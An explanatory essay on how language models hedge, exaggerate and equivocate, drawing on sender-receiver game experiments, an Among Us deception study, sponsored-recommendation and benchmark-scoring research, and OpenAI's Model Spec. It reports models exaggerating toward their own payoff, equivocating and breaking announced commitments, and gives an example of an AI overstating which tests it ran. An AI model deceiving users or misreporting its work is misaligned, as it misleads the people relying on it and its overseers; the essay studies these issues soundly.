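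A statistical program played the receiver. For each model, prompt and bias, it used four fifths of the messages to learn how messages related to states, then estimated the states behind the rest. To measure how informative the messages were, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and calculated the share of uncertainty about the state's bin that the receiver's response removed, called normalised mutual information. A score of 1 means the response always identifies the bin, and 0 means it reveals nothing about it.

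On this scale, the two-word equilibrium at a bias of 0.12 scores only 0.183. The uncertainty about 20 equally likely bins is ln 20, or 3.00. A message that is "low" 26% of the time and "high" 74% of the time can reduce this uncertainty by at most 0.57. The actual reduction is 0.55 out of 3.00, because the boundary at 0.26 falls inside a bin.

| Bias | Models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
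|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages. As the theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the bias grew, but at a bias of 0.12 they still scored 4.5 times as high as the equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

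The score also understates how well the receiver did, because even a small error can put the estimate in the wrong bin. At a bias of 0.12, the median sender's loss was 0.0163. A sender loses the square of the bias, 0.0144, under any language, so the receiver's loss was about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium.

The receiver did so well because the models exaggerated by a predictable amount. In state 0.3 with a bias of 0.12, a typical message was "0.42". A receiver who has learned the pattern subtracts 0.12 and recovers the state.

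The message "0.42" is false as a report of the state, but it may not be a lie. The prompt said that the receiver would choose an action after reading the message, so "0.42" could be a request to choose 0.42. The models added the bias to the state even when the prompt stressed honesty. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their messages across the three kinds of prompt were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The human senders at Clemson who expected to be believed also added their bias to the number they saw.

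Adding the bias b to the true state is not an equilibrium strategy in this game, but it could be one if false statements were penalized. Suppose the sender also loses (m − t)², the squared gap between the number she names and the true state. If she exaggerates by b and the receiver subtracts b, exaggerating slightly more would bring his action closer to her ideal, but the penalty would rise at the same rate as her gain. She therefore has no reason to change her report, at least away from the ends of the range. *Truth and Deception* (2026) examines a related model and finds that when lying carries no penalty, the sender can again communicate only intervals.

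The prompts imposed no such penalty on the models. Their training may have made them reluctant to say false things, but this is hard to reconcile with how readily they exaggerated when told to be honest. It seems simpler to suppose that they named the action with the highest payoff for themselves.

### Could the models have named the right intervals?

In another set of prompts, the researchers explained that the equilibrium consists of intervals and told each model how many there were, but left it to work out the boundaries. They counted an interval as correct if it matched one from the equilibrium to within 0.005. As a control, they also asked for two intervals too many. No equilibrium with that many intervals exists at any of the biases. The table shows how often each model named an interval from the true equilibrium, as a range across the four positive biases.

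| Model | Told the right number | Told a number that is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without reasoning | Less than 1% | 0% |

All four reasoning models could produce correct intervals, and the other four almost never did. A control prompt gave a false number of intervals to test whether a model computes the equilibrium or just supplies as many intervals as the prompt requests. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the false number and named an interval from the real equilibrium. GPT-5.5 usually accepted the false number and sent messages such as "Interval 9". It may have calculated the boundaries when the number was right, or it may have produced a set of intervals for whatever number it was given. The formula is also standard and probably appears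 in the models' training data, so even a correct answer doesn't show that a model derived it.

The researchers nearly missed these results. Their original program took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line relating those numbers to the states. This worked when the messages were plain numbers, but once the prompts mentioned intervals, some messages contained an interval's label and others its limits. The program treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval division in 80% of its messages, yet the program reported only two intervals and a score of 0.170.

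The corrected program handles each kind of message separately. It takes the midpoint of a stated interval, fits a line to plain numbers and calculates the average state for each label. GPT-5.5's score then rises to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. The percentages in the table come from a separate check of the intervals directly in the text, without any statistical receiver.

A separate mistake prevented the program from ever finding more than two intervals, even if a sender used seven perfectly. The program applied a penalty of 5.3 for each additional interval, although the total variation in 200 states is only about 17. Another version, which compared the meanings of messages but ignored the values of the numbers in them, classified nearly complete revelation as babbling. A study of this kind can easily report vagueness that results only from how its program analyzes messages.

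### Why intervals didn't pay

The models would have done worse by using intervals. With a bias of 0.12, a sender who always adds 0.12 to the state loses 0.0144 in every state, because the receiver learns to subtract the 0.12 and choose the true state. In the two-word equilibrium, the sender loses 0.0496 on average.

Whether the sender does better with exact reports or vague ones depends on the state. In state 0.3, her ideal action is 0.42. With exact reports the receiver chooses 0.30 and she loses 0.0144, but if she says "high" he chooses 0.63 and she loses 0.0441. In state 0.5, "high" is better for her, since 0.63 is very close to her ideal of 0.62. Such gains are too small to make up for her losses in other states.

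Complete revelation reduces the receiver's loss to zero, and the sender's expected loss always exceeds the receiver's by b², so the sender could not have done better by communicating any other way. When the researchers told the models the right number of intervals, the sender's loss rose in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

An ordinary sender can't commit herself to exact reports, but a model's habits act as a commitment because the statistical receiver learns them from its other messages. The model could still exploit him with a single message. If it said "0.54" in state 0.3, he would subtract the usual 0.12 and choose 0.42, the model's ideal action. But if it regularly exaggerated by this much, he would learn to subtract 0.24.

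The prompts didn't tell the models that the receiver would be a program of this kind, so we can't conclude that they gave exact numbers because they had calculated that doing so would benefit the sender. The same messages would have benefited the sender even more if the receiver had been credulous. If the receiver had taken "0.42" at face value, the sender would have lost nothing and the receiver would have lost 0.0144.

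Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that "nothing here shows what these models would do where vagueness pays", and say they would test this next. A suitable experiment would need a receiver who expects exaggeration before learning the sender's habits, or a penalty that applies to false statements but not to vague ones. Their results show that stating a conflict of interest in the prompt was not enough to make these eight models imprecise.

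### Algorithms that learn by playing

Much simpler algorithms do learn to send messages that each cover an interval if they learn by playing the game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two such algorithms play as sender and receiver, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Each kept a record of how well its options had worked, usually chose the best one and occasionally tried another. The messages had no meaning at first, so the sender could not simply name a number, as a language model can.

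In Condorelli and Furlan's study, the state was one of six numbers from 0 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart. In theory, complete honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, and babbling is the only equilibrium above 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, some communication is possible but not full honesty. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the most informative equilibrium uses one message for 0, another for 0.2 and 0.4, and a third for the rest. The algorithms settled on either the best equilibrium or the second best in this middle range. At small biases, they communicated less than they could have, and they reached complete honesty only when the bias was almost zero.

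This imprecision depends on how the receiver behaves. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) kept a learning sender but replaced the receiver with one who always knows the sender's current strategy and responds perfectly. They prove that the sender never settles on any equilibrium if the bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring states. In their simulations, with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all the highest states and was almost completely honest about the lower ones.

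The meanings of the messages for the lower states kept changing. Suppose each state starts with its own message. In one state, the sender learns that it gets a better action by using the message for a higher state, so it switches. The receiver adapts by choosing a lower action in response to that message, which gives the sender a reason to switch to a higher one again. Eventually the sender stops using the lowest message except in rare random experiments. That message then carries almost no information about the state, so the receiver responds to it with an action near the middle. This action suits the sender in states near the middle, so it starts using the abandoned message in those states, and the cycle continues.

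At any given moment the messages were still very informative, and both parties did better than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a company such as Airbnb, which recommends prices to its hosts, might therefore gain by letting a learning algorithm choose the wording. But real hosts may take time to notice that the algorithm has changed its strategy. The researchers expect less communication, and perhaps only babbling, if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender.

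Simple learning algorithms sent messages that each covered a range of states when the receiver learned alongside them, and mostly exact messages when the receiver adapted at once. The two studies also differ in the number of states and in whether the sender stops experimenting, so the receiver may not explain all of the difference in precision. Neither study used a language model, and neither shows what would happen if a company trained one to increase its profits from advice.

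### Evasive talk in a game of suspicion

Language models sound much vaguer in *Among Us*, a game in which most players are crew members and a few are secretly impostors. The crew win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor, while the impostors kill crew members and try to avoid suspicion. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version in which copies of the model Llama 3.2 controlled all the players.

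Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive remarks into three types. It classed 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." It classed 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment of relevant facts, and couldn't classify the rest. None of the three types was reliably associated with winning.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training may encourage equivocation by penalising obvious falsehoods but not vague evasions. This would resemble the human experiments in which people used vague messages to avoid lying. But the study can't test this explanation, because it includes no model without safety training and no version of the game in which the players' interests agree.

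It isn't clear that the impostors were vague because they had something to hide. Equivocation was also the most common label for remarks by the crew, who had no murders to conceal, so Llama 3.2 may talk this way in meetings whatever its role. Players equivocated more in games with more votes to eject someone, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. However, games with more ejections also have more meetings, which give players more opportunities to speak.

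The labels are uncertain too. On a sample of 50 remarks, Gemini's labels matched those of human judges 86% of the time, while the human judges agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Gemini can label equivocation as people do, but if lies make up about 2% of the remarks, a sample of 50 would contain very few, so it is a weak test of whether Gemini can identify them.

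The two games also differed in what the models had to describe. In the sender-receiver game, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models an exact number, and the easiest way to answer was to repeat or adjust it. A player in *Among Us* has to describe a confusing series of events that it only partly saw, so some of its vague remarks may accurately describe what it knows.

### Other biased advisers

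Older models also communicated more than theory predicts in a game about business forecasts. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and reports a forecast to a supplier, who decides how much capacity to build. The manufacturer always wants more capacity, so in theory its report should reveal nothing about demand. Human manufacturers nevertheless report higher forecasts when they expect more demand. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated the experiment with language models in both roles. For each additional unit of demand in the private forecast, the reported forecast rose by 0.39 units (GPT-4) to 0.99 units (Qwen-32B). Supplier models built more capacity when they received higher forecasts.

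The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 was less informative. A sender who always reports 100 plus 0.4 times the true forecast reveals the forecast completely to anyone who knows the rule. Informativeness depends on how consistently the sender follows the rule, which the slope alone can't measure.

An adviser can also favour its own side without being vague or stating a false number. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, study chatbots that face a conflict between the user's interests and those of the company that runs them. For example, a sponsored product may cost more than an equally good alternative. The chatbot can serve the sponsor by recommending the sponsored product, and that recommendation can be precise.

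Users may be able to counter this by asking for a more exact answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short user request removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The models evidently had no fixed goal of serving the sponsor, unlike the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, who would give a biased answer in any format the receiver requested.

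In *When Agents Lie*, models announced publicly what they would do and wrote a private plan before acting. When they broke their word, they had usually written in the plan that they would. In two of the games, this was true of more than 96% of the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. The exact numbers that models gave in Crawford and Sobel's game are therefore weak evidence of how they would speak in a different conflict of interest.

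## How should hedged or imprecise reports from AI systems be read?

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system whether its fix to her program works. "It probably works" may express real uncertainty, because the system couldn't run the program. "It should make the program more reliable in many situations" is so broad that it could hardly be false. "All the tests I ran passed" may be true even if the system ran only three of the forty tests, but she will probably infer that it ran all forty.

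She needs different evidence to judge each of these answers. If hedges express real uncertainty, the system should be wrong more often when it hedges than when it doesn't, and it may give a different answer when she asks again. To test the broad statement, she can ask a narrower question and add that a wrong guess won't be penalized. If the system then reliably gives the right answer, it had information that it left out. To check the claim about the tests, she can ask how many there were and compare the answer with the log.

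These checks can mislead her, because a broad statement may be the most precise one the evidence supports, and a system can repeat the same mistake every time she asks.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an automatic score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

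Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one. A right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile |
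|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Any |
| 1 | 0.2 | Above 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Above 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | Above 90% |

In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured how guessing less affects a model's score under ordinary grading. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the researchers counted the question as unanswered. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

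| Model | Without the check: right / wrong / no answer | With the check: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors, but it also lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.28.

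The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

This shows that the models were overconfident and that ordinary grading discourages correcting it. It doesn't show how much of the overconfidence the grading caused, since the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules. But such grading clearly encourages models to give overly precise answers, as well as to guess. A benchmark that accepts only an exact date gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", even when that is the best answer the model can honestly give.

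### Grading that rewards saying less

A grader who penalizes only false claims creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to 30 September than to any other date for a person's birthday, but that probability is well below 100%. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Answer | Chance that it is true | Expected score if only the exact date earns a point | Expected score if a false answer loses a point and a true one earns nothing |
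|---|---|---|---|
| "30 September" | 10% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| "In September" | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| "In autumn" | 80% | 0 | −0.2 |
| "On some day of the year" | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The model does best with one grader by naming a date that is probably wrong, and with the other by saying nothing useful. Neither grader gives it a reason to offer an approximate answer such as "in autumn".

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful answer in which its confidence reaches a stated threshold. When asked for a date, for example, it might answer "in September" at a threshold of 50%, "in autumn" at 75%, and "I don't know" at 90%. An examiner can check this by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds. The standard also makes the broad answer more informative, because a reader who knows that the threshold is 75% can infer that the model was less than 75% sure of any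 single month. Somebody still has to decide which true answers are useful, which is harder than marking a date right or wrong.

Users' preferences may also affect wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 announce that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Removing a caveat helps readers if the model attached it to every answer, but harms them if the caveat marked the answers most likely to be wrong. The notes give no figures showing which kind of caveat the update removed.

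### How much a hedge reveals now

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how well hedges indicate errors. They asked five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. Two of the researchers then classified the wording of the answers, counting phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but putting "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements.

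The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, but the error rate among hedged answers matters more to a reader. About 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones. A hedge was therefore a real warning, but an answer without one was only slightly less likely to be wrong than average.

The study also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less confident wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counted as half. A score of 1 means that the wording separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The models scored 0.56. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so in about 70% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both are hedged or neither is, and a reader can't use hedging to tell them apart.

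Other models may do better. The study included no proprietary ones and used the lowest available reasoning settings. Its standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedges. The two raters who coded the wording initially scored 0.498 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreed completely only after rereading their definitions. Since researchers with written definitions disagreed this much about what counts as a hedge, ordinary readers probably do too.

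Each question also had a version that left out its main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or the assumption behind the guess.

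A direct answer to an incomplete question can mislead even if it is correct on one reading. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. A user who gets a single name will naturally assume there was only one film, although the answer didn't include that claim.

Su and Cardie tested whether models notice ambiguity, using 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made them less likely to ask.

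Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without revealing it. Their evidence for recognition is weaker than this suggests, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. Still, the gap between what the models said when asked about ambiguity and what they mentioned unprompted is large enough to matter. A user who suspects that a question has several readings would do better to ask about that separately than to wait for the model to mention it.

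Readers may also take a model's wording too seriously. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on whatever confidence a model expressed. If interpretations of "probably" vary as much as those of "fair chance" did in the Good Judgment workshops, two users could act quite differently on the same answer.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, they should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. They should normally use conversational language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. For uncertain quantities, they should use round numbers, ranges, or words like "about" or "around". For example, a model may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127", when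 asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age.

OpenAI doesn't want vagueness for its own sake. One of its examples of a bad answer, to a question about a company's motives, is little more than "it's hard to say". Its examples aren't entirely consistent, though, since it approves of an answer that gives the population of Paraguay as "approximately 6,972,807", even though that figure isn't rounded.

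The document also ranks possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking gives a model a reason to hedge, but it doesn't determine how unsure the model should be before it does. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −4 and −12 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

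- 10p − 12(1 − p) from a confident answer
- 8p − 4(1 − p) from a hedged answer
- 0 from no answer.

The model should decline to answer when its confidence is below 33%, hedge between 33% and 80%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident error loses 6 points instead of 12, the ranking is the same, but the model should stop hedging at 50%. "I think" would then mean "between 33% and 50%". If users knew the scores, the hedge would be an imprecise message with sharp limits, like "low" and "high" in Crawford and Sobel's game. OpenAI has published the ranking without any scores, so users can't work out the limits. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe the company's ranking of right, missing and wrong answers as "vague".

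Some of the permitted hedges express no uncertainty. By default, OpenAI forbids its models to lie or to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, but a developer can override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it is built on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

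A model asked for explicitly confidential information should refuse if it can, but an evasive answer is better than a lie, and even a lie is better than revealing the secret. Refusing doesn't always work, because if a model refused only when a user had guessed the secret correctly, every refusal would confirm the guess. In such cases the model has to answer as if it knew nothing. OpenAI expects these cases to be extremely rare in normal use, but a user who comes across one can't tell from the wording whether the model is hiding something or honestly doesn't know.

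OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its list of changes for August 2026 includes a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and mentions no change to the default on percentages, though it doesn't list every edit. The models also may not behave as the rules describe, since OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the Model Spec is partly a target for future behaviour.

### When a number is better than a hedge

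Applying economic models of vague language to chatbots is an inference, because economists didn't design the models for them. If a chatbot's objectives match its user's, Lipman's theorem implies that a stated probability or range should do at least as well as a hedge, provided that stating it takes no extra effort.

Suppose "I think" covers every confidence level from 33% to 80%, all equally likely. The user gains 1 if she acts on a right answer and loses 1 if she acts on a wrong one. When she hears "I think", she puts the chance that the answer is right at 57%, so she acts, and gains 0.13 on average. If the system told her its exact confidence, she would act only when it was above 50%, and her average gain would rise to 0.19. If she were willing to act at any confidence above 20%, knowing the exact number would not change her decision. This agrees with OpenAI's rule of thumb that uncertainty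 matters when it could change what the user does.

The calculation assumes that the system's confidence is accurate, and the tests with penalties suggest that it often isn't. Inaccurate confidence figures can still be useful if they are wrong in a consistent way. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a user who knows this can read "90%" as 70%. A system without a meaningful number to give may do better with a vague phrase, as the guest who said "around forty" did. OpenAI's preference for conversational language therefore seems reasonable for casual questions. But a user choosing between treatments or deciding whether a bridge is safe has good reason to ask for the number or range that the default leaves out.

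A biased system can give a false number when asked for one. Suppose a company trains a system to sound confident because confident advice sells more of its products. If nothing discourages exaggeration, we should expect the system to claim to be 100% sure every time, so the user learns nothing from the figure.

A designer can change this by penalising inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the system states a probability q that its answer is right, and loses (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The system then always minimises its expected loss by stating its true confidence. For example, if its true confidence is 60%, its expected loss is 0.24 when it states 60% and 0.33 when it states 90%.

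Suppose the company also rewards the system with 0.2q for sounding sure. Its best report is then its true confidence plus 10 percentage points. A user who knows this can subtract 10, much as the statistical receiver subtracted the bias from language models' messages in the sender-receiver game. But the system reports "100%" for every confidence level of 90% or more, so she cannot tell those levels apart.

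Without such a penalty, a range may be all that a biased system can credibly report. If the bias is larger, noise might help, but not while the user can ask the system for an exact answer. A designer could restore the noise by adding a separate program that garbles the system's reports at a known rate, like the mediator who passed on only some messages. But a designer with that much control could probably change the system's incentives instead, which would allow exact reports.

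### Reports that someone can check

The best argument for asking even a biased system for numbers is that people can check them. If a system gives 100 separate answers at 90% confidence and only 60 are right, it has clearly exaggerated its confidence. Nobody can check 100 answers marked "probably" in this way until someone decides what "probably" means. The cheap-talk models leave out this advantage because they assume that nobody can check messages and that the parties meet only once.

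Both assumptions often fail for AI systems. The same model answers millions of questions, so its record builds up much faster than any human adviser's. A single user sees little of this record, but a developer or an independent tester can collect it and publish how often answers at each level of confidence were right. The developer can then train the model on the results. This works only if the tested answers resemble the ones users rely on. A model could be well calibrated on trivia with known answers and still exaggerate when it recommends a sponsor's product, where nobody learns what the best choice would have been. In such cases, as the experiments with people suggested, demanding exact figures may only lead the model to give precise but false ones.

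Asking an AI system for details that can be checked is sometimes more useful than asking for a percentage. The programmer whose AI system reports that all its tests passed would learn more by asking which tests it ran, which it skipped and the result of each than by asking how sure it is that the repair works. She can compare every part of the detailed answer with the log, whereas "95%" would be hard to check for a single repair.
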